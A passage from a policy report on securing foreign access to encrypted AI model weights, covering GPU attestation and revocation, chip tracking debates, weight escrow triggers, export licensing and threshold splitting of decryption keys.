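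There is no public record of a chip maker revoking a foreign customer's certificates on a government's orders, so the danger is inferred from the design. NVIDIA and the two main makers of server processors, Intel and AMD, are all American, and the Commerce Department could try to make them revoke certificates with the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026. It could also target particular chips, since NVIDIA (2026) reserves the right, in its terms for this technology, to collect the internet address and unique identity of each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) whose state it verifies. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything the verifier checks, also provides for a certificate that is on hold, for which the verifier issues a warning. In ordinary certificate practice, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can lift. A government could use one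 to interrupt access briefly if the key server's rules treated the warning as a refusal.

Attestation can also fail by accident. On some of its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the chip can stay in service. NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the chip's fingerprints and can make attestation fail under certain driver versions. In August 2025 the company also changed how customers log in to its revocation service, and NVIDIA's *Releases* says the new method did not work with older client software. A recipient on good terms with its supplier would fix either problem by downloading newer software, but during a dispute it would have trouble telling such a fault from a deliberate cutoff, as Ukraine did when the White House spoke of a malfunction in Starshield.

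### Limiting which chips can open the model

Each attestation contains the chip's model and a unique identifier, so a developer's release rules can admit every chip of one type or only a list of individual chips. A list protects the developer because a thief who copied the encrypted file could not open it on other chips, and the recipient could not secretly move the model to a larger cluster.

However, the recipient then needs permission for every spare part. If it ran the model on 1,000 listed GPUs and 5 per cent of them failed each year, it would need a replacement added to the list about once a week. If the supplier stopped answering, the installation would gradually shrink, much as an air force shut out of the shared pool of F-35 parts would have fewer and fewer working aircraft.

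Security specialists want more hardware of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks the field's most important tasks, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Protecting weights in trusted execution environments came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module built specially to hold weights came eighth. The concern is theft by hostile states. But a module that reliably kept weights from a thief would just as reliably keep them from a recipient whose supplier had withdrawn the key, so progress on this hardware is likely to give suppliers more power over recipients.

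### What works offline, and for how long

Running a large model this way normally involves two chip makers. Intel explains that a GPU's protected environment relies on the one in the central processor (CPU), which establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data passing between them. The tested set-up in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs. Fortanix, a security company whose software manages such systems, checks the processor's report through a service run by AMD, Intel or Microsoft, and the GPU's report through NVIDIA. It then combines the results, so either chip maker can make the combined check fail.

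The verifier can check a signature offline indefinitely, because the check is only arithmetic. But the information about which chips and software remain acceptable goes out of date, and the three vendors handle this differently.

| Vendor | What the verifier needs | Can the customer keep a local copy? | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chip certificates, the status of each firmware version, revocation lists | Yes, on a caching server | Usually about 30 days before the status data expire |
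| AMD | A certificate for each chip and firmware version, revocation lists | Yes, on the machine itself | Up to seven years for the certificate, if the firmware stays the same |
| NVIDIA | Chip certificates, approved fingerprints, answers about revocation | Yes, with NVIDIA's caching software and its agreement | No single period; it depends on the dates in NVIDIA's answers and on the key server's rules |

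By the same arithmetic as for expiring permits, a site that refreshed its Intel data weekly would have 23 to 30 days left if Intel stopped providing updates, enough to have covered June's 19-day cutoff. AMD's arrangement appears to allow much more time, but most of that advantage is lost if the verifier requires a recent revocation list. Installing new firmware also changes an AMD chip's signing key, so the owner then needs a new certificate from AMD.

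NVIDIA's arrangement depends most on a live connection. NVIDIA gives the label "Most Secure" to the option that sends all evidence to its own servers (*Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*). Customers can run the verifier themselves, but it still calls NVIDIA's cloud for approved fingerprints and revocation status (*Attestation using Local Verifier*). Intel's locally run GPU verifier needs the same data. Such a verifier times out on a network with no outside connection.

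NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, software that stores attestation data on the customer's premises, for isolated sites. *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Any commercial use of the protected mode also requires a paid, fixed-term licence. Customers who run attestation on their own premises therefore still depend on a contract that NVIDIA can decline to renew.

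NVIDIA has loosened its rules on stored data. Its November 2025 terms (NVIDIA, 2025) required a company that served its own customers from stored data to refresh the data every 24 hours or label it stale. The September 2026 version drops the 24-hour limit and requires the company to publish how often it refreshes the data. This helps a national data centre serving ministries, though the old rule required only a label and did not stop the model from running.

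The verifier can also check that an answer about revocation is new by including a fresh nonce in its query and requiring the same nonce in the answer. A stored answer cannot contain a nonce generated after it was stored, so an offline key server has to waive this check. Its rules must allow this before the connection fails, and in NVIDIA's blueprint the developer writes those rules.

### The quarrel over kill switches and location checks

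Governments have mostly debated other controls, which would report a chip's location or disable it. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report, says the bill would accept site inspections, company declarations or location signals as ways to track a chip. The strictest version would require a GPU to signal its location whenever it comes online.

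Beijing reacted within weeks. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that the technology to locate NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a back door with the summons. NVIDIA denied having one, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could take over any such control.

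No one has shown Nvidia's denial of a kill switch to be false, but it does not cover every way a buyer of encrypted weights could lose access. A chip with no kill switch can still fail attestation if its maker revokes its certificate, and the encrypted model will then not start. Chinese companies used the H20 chips in dispute mostly for models whose weights they held in readable form, and revocation does not affect those models.

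Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The chip's owner can delay the answer, so a late one does not prove that the chip is far away. The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if someone extracts the key, another machine nearer the server can answer in the chip's place.

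The industry seems to have taken different positions in public and in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

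NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 it presented the same tool as a defence against smuggling and made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the announcement to matter particularly for NVIDIA's partners in Malaysia and Singapore, which are subject to new US rules on remote access to chips.

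Fleet Intelligence reports on chips rather than stopping them. More troubling for a buyer, it went from an optional tool to a condition of doing business in under a year. Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which someone would have to verify before the chip could connect. That would make the online licence a legal requirement as well as a technical one, and it would apply to owners who hold their weights in readable form.

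None of this was law in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. The scandal around NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was testifying to the Senate that week, had given the bills new momentum. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

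### Remedies and what they cost

Every way of reducing the maker's power over a recipient also slows the response when a chip's security turns out to be broken. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments, especially when they had physical access to the hardware, as a recipient state does. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A supplier asked to accept any of these remedies will consider the risk that the recipient will try to steal the secrets the chips protect.

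Several independent roots of trust would help only if one could substitute for another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two vendors has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing approval in a given year, and that they act independently. If the model needs both approvals, as in the Dell server, the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If either approval is enough, the chance falls to 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. Two American companies under one export-control law would not act independently, so one vendor would need to be outside the supplier state's reach. The recipient would also have to buy two sets of machines. Accepting either vendor's chips would also increase the risk of theft. If each vendor's chips have a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes the weights, the risk rises to 9.75 per cent.

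Locally held verification data and long-lived certificates are cheaper and can delay a loss of access, but a key server working from month-old data will release the weights to a chip that the maker revoked three weeks ago. How much this matters depends on who first finds a flaw in the chip. At ten gigabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes less than a quarter of an hour to copy, so an attacker with a working method will finish long before even a daily update arrives. Fast revocation is most useful when the maker or an honest researcher finds the flaw before attackers learn how to use it. A sensible compromise would let the key server rely on old data to restart an approved model on approved machines, but require fresh data for new models and new chips.

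A recipient could go further and become its own root of trust by inspecting the chips when they arrived, recording their public keys and signing certificates for them itself. The key server would then consult this local register. A revoked chip can still sign, so a later revocation by the maker would have no effect. This follows from how digital signatures work, but no one sells it as a product. The developer would have to agree to it in the release rules, and would give up the maker's warnings unless the recipient chose to act on them. Who should control the decryption key itself is a separate problem, and some propose splitting the key among several states.

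Auditable hardware addresses the suspicion that set off the H20 dispute. If outside engineers could study a chip's design and test samples, a buyer would not have to rely on the maker's denial. But detailed access also helps attackers find flaws in the chip, and an audit covers only the firmware that the auditors saw. If a recipient insisted on auditing each new firmware version before installing it, its chips would stay vulnerable for longer after each flaw was discovered.

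Scher and Thiergart discuss a more ambitious design, a separate secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and supervise it, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The supplier and recipient could in principle specify the processor together and both inspect it. But it would also be able to control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, so whoever signed its firmware would hold much the same power that worries recipients now.

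## Holding model weights in escrow

A recipient whose encrypted model depends on the developer's key server can use its copy only while the developer allows it. Weight escrow would take that decision away from the developer. The developer deposits the model with a third party, the custodian, which must hand it over to the recipient when a stated event, the release trigger, occurs. Software companies have offered business customers this kind of protection for decades, and practitioners already know most of its weak points.

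### Escrow in the software trade

A firm that buys a program normally receives only object code, which machines run. If the vendor disappears, the firm can keep running the program but cannot fix it without the source code, which programmers write. Under source code escrow, the vendor deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the firm if the vendor fails in one of the ways the contract lists.

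According to SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a legal guide for customers, a vendor will want a minimal definition of the deposit, few release events and a right to challenge any release, while the customer will want the reverse. The customer will also want the right to pay the agent's fees itself, since the agent may end the agreement if the vendor stops paying. Many customers treat escrow as a side issue and sign the vendor's standard form at the last minute.

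An untested deposit may be incomplete, unusable or even unreadable, according to Escode's *Why Would You Verify your Software Escrow Deposit?* (2021). Escode is an escrow agent that sells tests of deposits, but the SCL guide also recommends them. Escode's *FAQs Verification Services* says a test takes from half a day to five days, and advises one after every significant update and at least once a year for critical software.

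Contracts usually list three release events: the vendor breaches the licence agreement, stops operating normally or goes bankrupt. Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) reports that bankruptcy was the most common cause of release when the dot-com boom ended, but that lack of support had overtaken it by 2018. To request release, the customer sends the agent written notice, which the agent forwards to the vendor. Under the procedure in Escode's *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021), the vendor then has ten business days to respond. If the vendor agrees or stays silent, the agent releases the deposit. If the vendor states in writing that the event never happened or that it has fixed the problem, the parties go to dispute resolution.

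Nobody seems to have published how often escrowed source code is released, or how many customers then got the software running. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, thought releases were so rare that escrow might be unnecessary. A low rate could mean that vendors seldom fail, or that customers of a failed vendor buy another product. A state that lost access to the best available model could only replace it with a worse one.

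Internet domain names have a better public record. ICANN, the body that coordinates them, requires the registries that run endings such as .wed to keep their data in escrow, and it has standby operators under contract to take over a registry that fails. It may activate one when downtime in any of five critical functions reaches an emergency threshold (ICANN, 2017). It first did so with .wed in December 2017, and *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (ICANN, 2021) reports that this was still the only case more than three years later. The .desi registry, which had nearly 1,900 names, followed in 2023 at its operator's request (ICANN, *DESI to be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program*, 2023). *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* (Murphy, 2024) reports five more in July 2024, four of which had never opened to the public. That makes at least seven takeovers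 in under seven years, all of small and fairly simple services.

The ICANN scheme is a better model for AI than software escrow because its standby operator already has the machines and staff to run the service. A software escrow agent hands over a package that the customer must then learn to use.

### What the developer would have to deposit

A hospital or tax office could do little with only a model's weights and a description of its architecture, even though the two together make a working model. The SCL guide recommends that software customers ask for everything a reasonably skilled programmer would need, including the compiler and the names of the engineers who wrote the code. An equivalent list for a large AI model might look like this.

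| Deposit | What the recipient uses it for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Loading the model | Nothing runs |
| Inference code | Spreading the model across many GPUs and serving many users at once | Engineers write their own, which takes time and may give different answers |
| Safety filters | Blocking dangerous requests and answers | The recipient runs a less guarded model than the one it was buying |
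| Documentation and test questions with expected answers | Confirming that this is the right model, undamaged | A weakened or corrupted copy may pass unnoticed |
| Fine-tuning tools | Adapting the model to local law, language and software | The model stays as the developer left it |
| Rights to third-party software | Running the whole system lawfully | The recipient depends on another supplier's goodwill |

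The filters matter more than they would in ordinary software, because a custodian holding only the weights of Fable 5 might have had something closer to the less guarded Mythos 5. A developer would therefore insist on including them, although a recipient with readable weights could later remove the filters.

The SCL guide also suggests a warranty that the source code contains no lock or "time bomb" that would make it unusable. Such a warranty would be harder to check for a model, because engineers can't read weights the way they read source code and so can't rule out that training has taught the model to fail on a certain date. The custodian could run the deposit on isolated machines with the clock set forward, which would catch a crude time bomb but not one triggered by an unusual phrase.

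The recipient also needs hardware. Suppose the model has a terabyte of weights and each GPU has 150 gigabytes of memory. Seven GPUs hold the weights and an eighth leaves room for working data, so one eight-GPU server runs one copy. If each server handles 100 requests at a time, and public services send 10,000 at the busiest moment, the country needs 100 servers, or 800 GPUs. It could run a weaker open model on them in normal times and switch them to the escrowed model in an emergency.

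It also needs engineers who have operated this model before. They might not be able to ask the developer for help, since the June order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. The contract has to specify who may use the released copy. Ordinary software escrow only lets the customer maintain the service it was already buying, and requires it to keep the material confidential. A government would want explicit permission for hospitals, contractors and perhaps private firms to use the model, and for its own engineers to fine-tune it.

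### Four release triggers

**A government order.** This trigger goes straight to what recipients fear, but it is surprisingly difficult to draft. The June letter imposed a licence requirement on foreign access and left the complete shutdown to Anthropic, so the company's lawyers could have argued that no order had ended the service. Such letters are also confidential. This one became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

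A genuine safety recall that applied to domestic users too could trigger a badly drafted clause. A government could also evade the clause by asking the company informally instead of issuing an order. In June 2026 another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as part of a voluntary arrangement, so a custodian waiting for an order would not have received one.

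Escrow terms also have to account for partial restoration of access. The letter that brought Mythos 5 back on 26 June restored access only for the organisations listed in an annex (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The condition for releasing the weights has to specify the recipient's own access, or the supplier can avoid releasing them by showing that someone else has access.

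A set number of days without service is the easiest release trigger to prove, because an outage can be measured. ICANN's contracts also show how to respond in stages. Its staff contact the registry when downtime reaches 10 per cent of the emergency threshold, according to a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *initiated by ICANN*. An AI version would need independently controlled monitors in several places. Otherwise a cut cable or an unpaid bill could trigger a release, and a recipient could block its own connection to obtain the weights.

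A supplier could evade a simple count by restoring service for an hour just before the deadline. It could also offer an older model, as Anthropic did throughout June, and claim that service had continued. The contract should therefore count total outage time over a month and set a minimum score on agreed test questions. The length of the trigger period matters just as much. Commerce withdrew the June controls after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), so a 30-day trigger would never have fired.

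**Insolvency** is the trigger escrow agents know best and the one least related to a political cutoff. It would not have released the weights in June. It can release them unnecessarily when a company enters bankruptcy to reorganise its debts but keeps serving its customers. It can also fail to release them when customers lose access, since a solvent company may discontinue a model after a merger, which Escode calls "product bankruptcy".

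American law can also delay the release. A bankrupt company may keep or reject contracts that both sides are still performing, according to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code gives licensees of intellectual property some protection, and *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology* (Westermeier, 2010) examines how it applies to source code escrow. Escode warns customers to settle their rights before a vendor goes bankrupt, because trying to negotiate more afterward may conflict with that section.

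**An arbitrator's finding** is the trigger least likely to fire by mistake, because arbitrators hear both sides. It is also the slowest. A supplier can delay by contesting the panel's authority or by refusing to produce a confidential government letter. Ordinary litigation gives some idea of the timing. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order on 23 June, 11 days after it took effect, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

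A false release would seriously harm the supplier, because a recipient that has had readable weights cannot prove it kept no copy. Suppliers will therefore ask for slow triggers and a broad right to object. A release in two stages might satisfy both sides. After a measured outage, the recipient would be entitled to run an encrypted copy on a short permit that the custodian renews. An arbitrator would later decide whether the recipient should receive the weights in readable form. The first stage relies on protected hardware, so the chip maker would have the same power over certificates as in any encrypted delivery.

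### From cutoff to restored service

The June cutoff provides a way to compare ordinary commercial terms with a standby system. Suppose the recipient is in Frankfurt, where the order arrived at 11:21 on Friday night, and the models stop at 2 a.m. on Saturday. Under both arrangements, the recipient already has suitable machines and the supplier does not object.

The commercial version uses Escode's ten business days and allows five business days to rebuild and test the system. In the hypothetical standby version, the recipient already has the encrypted model on its machines, and its staff have rehearsed. The trigger is 72 hours without service. The supplier then has 24 hours to object, and can do so only on the ground that the service is working.

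| Step | Commercial terms | Standby system |
|---|---|---|
| Service stops | Sat 13 June, 2 a.m. | Sat 13 June, 2 a.m. |
| Alarm | Mon 15 June, when the recipient sends notice | Sat 13 June, 9 a.m., at 10 per cent of the threshold |
| Period for objections begins | Mon 15 June | Tue 16 June, 2 a.m. |
| Period for objections ends | Mon 29 June | Wed 17 June, 2 a.m. |
| Custodian releases | Tue 30 June, the whole deposit | Wed 17 June, 3 a.m., the key only |
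| Recipient loads and tests the model | 1 to 7 July | 17 to 18 June |
| Service resumes | Tue 7 July | Thu 18 June, 9 a.m. |
| Time without service | More than 24 days | 5 days 7 hours |

Under commercial terms, the custodian would have released the deposit on the day Commerce lifted its controls, and the recipient would have started using its copy almost a week after Fable 5 returned. The standby system would have saved nearly two weeks. Waiting takes up 96 of its 127 hours, so a 24-hour trigger would cut the interruption to 3 days 7 hours but cause more false alarms. A hospital would still need a weaker model for those days.

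A recipient without machines would wait much longer under either set of terms, perhaps months. The standby timetable also assumes that the custodian would hand over the key on 17 June, when the American order was still in force.

### Whether the deposit needs a licence, and who can withdraw it

Handing over weights is probably a release of technology under US export rules, according to Harvard Law Review, so the doubts about whether remote use is an export hardly apply to it. But technology can fall under those rules without needing a licence, and the position on weights is unsettled. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled them. Harvard Law Review says the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule is only unenforced, it might be revived faster than if it had been rescinded.

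Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June. That letter covered exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. If the department's reading of its powers is right, a custodian in Frankfurt would therefore have needed a licence to pass weights to a ministry in the same city. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls beforehand and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration has since drawn up a framework for frontier models but had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists as uncertain whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

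Obtaining a licence in advance provides only limited assurance of access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally issues these licences for four years, though multi-year projects may receive longer ones. But its rules allow it to revise, suspend or revoke any licence "in whole or in part, without notice", and without having to show a violation. When BIS clarified this power in 2011, it explained in its *Export Administration Regulations* that it might also revoke a licence because of a later foreign policy interest. A supplier can therefore promise to apply for a licence but cannot guarantee that it will last.

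Revocation makes the next transfer unlawful under US law, but it doesn't erase a copy that is already abroad. A recipient who got readable weights before the dispute therefore still has them. If a custodian still holds the weights, the recipient needs one more transfer, which revocation would make unlawful.

Encryption can postpone the need for an export licence until the developer hands over the key. Storing unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it, the storage country is not on a list of embargoed destinations, and no third party has the means of decryption (BIS, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*). A developer could thus place an encrypted copy in Frankfurt without a licence, provided it kept the key. BIS's *Transfer of access information* (2016) requires the same kind of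 authorisation for handing over the key as for the software itself, if the person handing it over knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

The parties could easily make a deposit under this exemption, but opening it when the recipient needs it would be unlawful. They could instead obtain a licence for the key at the start and move it abroad while relations are good. A foreign custodian who later released the key in defiance of an order would still be breaking American law, but the US government would have to stop the custodian rather than instruct the developer.

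### Who could hold the deposit

A private escrow agent has procedures and experience, but little reason to defy a government. An American agent could receive a letter like the one that threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. American police can't reach an agent abroad, but American rules still apply to it. BIS counts sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another as a re-export. It can also issue a temporary order denying export privileges to prevent an imminent violation, under eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*. An agent with thousands of ordinary clients probably wouldn't risk losing American software over one deposit. Mezrich also criticizes agents for accepting only limited liability, so a state left without its model would get little by suing one.

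A neutral state could do more by passing a law that requires the custodian to release the deposit and forbids it to obey foreign orders. Its own courts would enforce that law. But the state probably buys American chips and models itself, and its banks need access to dollars, so the United States could retaliate for a release by restricting any of these, even without legal authority over the vault. The neutral state would have to take that risk for the sake of another country.

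An international body could have immunity from national courts under its founding treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would both promote access and monitor safeguards. Such an agency might suit the role of custodian, but its monitoring role would give it a reason to refuse a release whenever a supplier called the model dangerous. Immunity from courts also doesn't stop a state from imposing sanctions on an international body's officials, as the United States did to judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in 2025. If the supplier state sat on the agency's board, the recipient would have to examine the voting rules closely.

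Foreign courts have less power over the recipient than over any other possible custodian, but developers will also trust it least. The recipient could hold readable weights only if the developer accepted that it might use them before a release was triggered. An encrypted copy is easier to negotiate and saves time in an emergency, but whoever has the key then controls access to the weights. The supplier state could also retaliate after a release by withholding chips or the next model.

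A custodian's formal neutrality therefore matters less than what the supplier state can take away from it. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* lists standby operators in Canada, China and Britain, an arrangement that spreads this kind of risk. An AI scheme could likewise keep the encrypted model with the recipient and divide the key among several states, so that pressure on one of them would not be enough to block access. Every extra copy of readable weights also gives thieves another target. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A custodian would need better security than those companies had then.

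### A bond instead of a copy

Patell and Guest describe a different use of escrow, in which a state deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it if it breaks its promise. A supplier state could back a promise of access this way. It would then lose more by ending access, but the forfeit would not restore the recipient's service.

The bond adds to the other costs of breaking the promise, *C*, which may be less than the gain from breaking it, *G*. If the supplier deposits a bond worth *B* and thinks it would lose the bond with probability *p*, it keeps the promise when *C* + *pB* is greater than *G*. With a gain of $10 billion, other costs of $6 billion and a 50% chance of losing the bond, the bond must exceed $8 billion.

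Patell and Guest identify three difficulties, and the first is when to return the deposit. If the supplier gets it back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the day after. They suggest depositing something that can stay in escrow indefinitely because the owner can still use it. For example, the supplier could house many AI chips in a country it does not control and operate them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the supplier reneged. Alternatively, the supplier could get its deposit back long after AI development had passed an agreed threshold, which would at least give the other side time to prepare.

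The size of the bond is just as much of a problem. A bond large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and like any other penalty, it can become too small if the gain grows. If the gain in the example doubled to $20 billion, the necessary bond would rise from $8 billion to $28 billion. Patell and Guest speculate about using deposits that grow over time, or objects that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

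The remaining worry is that a strong depositor might take the bond back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed a breach, because the depositor would then have to move against the host and its victim at the same time. Force is unlikely in a dispute between allies over AI supply, but threats of tariffs or lost military aid could have much the same effect on *p*, because a host that doubts it can bear the consequences of seizing the chips will probably not seize them.

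A bond of chips has a further problem when the supplier is a private company, because the company would lose the chips but its government decides on the cutoff. Commerce went ahead with its order in June even though it shut down Anthropic's newest products, so *B* counts only to the extent that officials care about the company's losses. The bond would still put hardware on the recipient's soil, and the recipient could use seized chips to run any readable weights it held. Hosted chips might therefore work better as a supplement to a weight escrow than as a replacement for it.

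Patell and Guest classify the whole idea as speculative and think the United States very unlikely to accept it today.

### What suppliers offer instead

No government or AI laboratory has announced putting a model's weights in escrow to guarantee another country's access. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell "sovereign" packages that give customers more control over data, machines and local installation. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages often change how a country depends on the suppliers without ending that dependence.

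Some parts of an escrow system for model weights already exist. NVIDIA's blueprint puts an encrypted model on the customer's premises, and escrow agents know how to test a deposit and process a claim. But nobody offers a custodian that holds the key and has a duty to release it even if the developer objects. Developers have reason to hold back, because one mistaken release could permanently give away their most valuable asset. A developer and a friendly government could first try the procedure with a model the developer had already replaced. The recipient would get only an older model to fall back on, but both sides would learn how long a release takes and whether the Commerce Department would license the key.

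## Splitting the decryption key among several states

A custodian who alone holds the key to an escrowed model is a single target for pressure. A threshold scheme spreads this risk by splitting the key among *n* holders, so that any *t* of them can use it together but a smaller group cannot. The encrypted weights are not split. The key is about 32 bytes long, and each holder's part is no longer than the key itself, so a government could keep its part in a safe.

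### Three shares of one number

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. It uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, numbered 0 to 12, 14 is the same as 1 and −4 is the same as 9.

Suppose the key is 9, and three states want to hold it so that any two can recover it, which is a 2-of-3 split. Whoever sets up the split draws a random slope, say 5, and gets the line

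*f*(*x*) = 9 + 5*x* (mod 13)

The key is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Each state's share is the height at the *x* that matches its number. State 1 receives 14, which is 1 on this clock. State 2 receives 19, or 6, and state 3 receives 24, or 11.

States 1 and 3 can now recover the key. The line rises from 1 to 11 in two steps, so its slope is 5. One step back from state 1's point, the line's value is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 9 modulo 13, so the key is 9. The other two pairs of states get the same key.

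State 2 learns nothing about the key from its share, 6, alone. A key of 0 with a slope of 3 would produce that share, and so would a key of 1 with a slope of 9. Exactly one slope fits each of the 13 possible keys, and the slope was chosen at random, so all 13 keys remain equally likely however much computing power state 2 has. Real schemes replace 13 with a prime number of nearly 80 digits. For a higher threshold *t*, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, a curve that takes *t* points to determine.

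### Using the key without assembling it

Plain Shamir sharing exposes the key twice, first to whoever splits it and again on the machine where the holders pool their shares. Threshold decryption removes the second exposure because the holders use their shares without pooling them.

States 1 and 3 could also have found the key by adding 8 times the first share to 6 times the third: 8 × 1 + 6 × 11 = 74, which is 9 on the 13-hour clock. The multipliers depend only on which states take part, so they need not be secret. The developer encrypts the model's own key so that unlocking it requires *C*⁹, a public number *C* raised to the power of the states' joint key. State 1 sends *C*¹ and state 3 sends *C*¹¹. The receiving machine computes (*C*¹)⁸ × (*C*¹¹)⁶ = *C*⁷⁴, which equals *C*⁹ because the exponents also wrap round. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the shares from these powers.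 The states can therefore reuse their shares for the next model and make a new decision about whether to open it.

Key generation without a dealer removes the first exposure. Each state draws a secret line, sends every other state one point on it, and adds the points it receives to a point from its own line. The sum of these lines is also a line. If the three states' lines start at 4, 8 and 10, the joint key is 22, which is 9 modulo 13, and no state knows it. Each state also publishes a commitment to its line so that the others can detect inconsistent points. The developer needs only the resulting public key.

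Shares can leak over the years, and alliances change, so the holders renew their shares by adding a random line that has height 0 at *x* = 0, which leaves the key unchanged. A line with a slope of 4 adds 4, 8 and 12 to the three shares, which go from 1, 6 and 11 to 5, 1 and 10. A spy who stole state 1's old share and state 3's new one would calculate the wrong key, 3. When a member leaves, the others renew without it, and its old share can't be combined with their new ones to find the key. This works only if enough of them erase their old shares. In a 6-of-9 split, at least four of the eight remaining members must do so, or the departed member could still combine its share with five other old ones and recover the key.

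### Six to open, four to block

If *n* holders have equal shares of the key and the threshold is *t*, any *t* of them can decrypt the model. A blocking coalition takes *n* − *t* + 1 holders, because their refusal leaves only *t* − 1 willing holders.

The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a clause of this kind in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), which sketches a treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Splitting the decryption key instead would give members the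 same control and leave them far less data to store.

Any six of the nine states could therefore open the model, and any four could block its opening. The United States would need three others to block. The five English-speaking members could block together but would need one more state to open the model. The other four, which MacAskill chose for their place in the chip supply chain, could also block together.

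The clause is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project's AGI for itself. A recipient that wants guaranteed supply needs something closer to the opposite, a rule that makes access hard to block. Raising the number of holders who must agree makes an unjustified request less likely to succeed, but it also makes a justified one more likely to fail. For example, suppose each of nine holders has a 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified request and a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an unjustified one, and that they decide independently.

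| Threshold | Holders needed to block | Justified release fails | Unjustified release succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 87% | Under 0.0001% |

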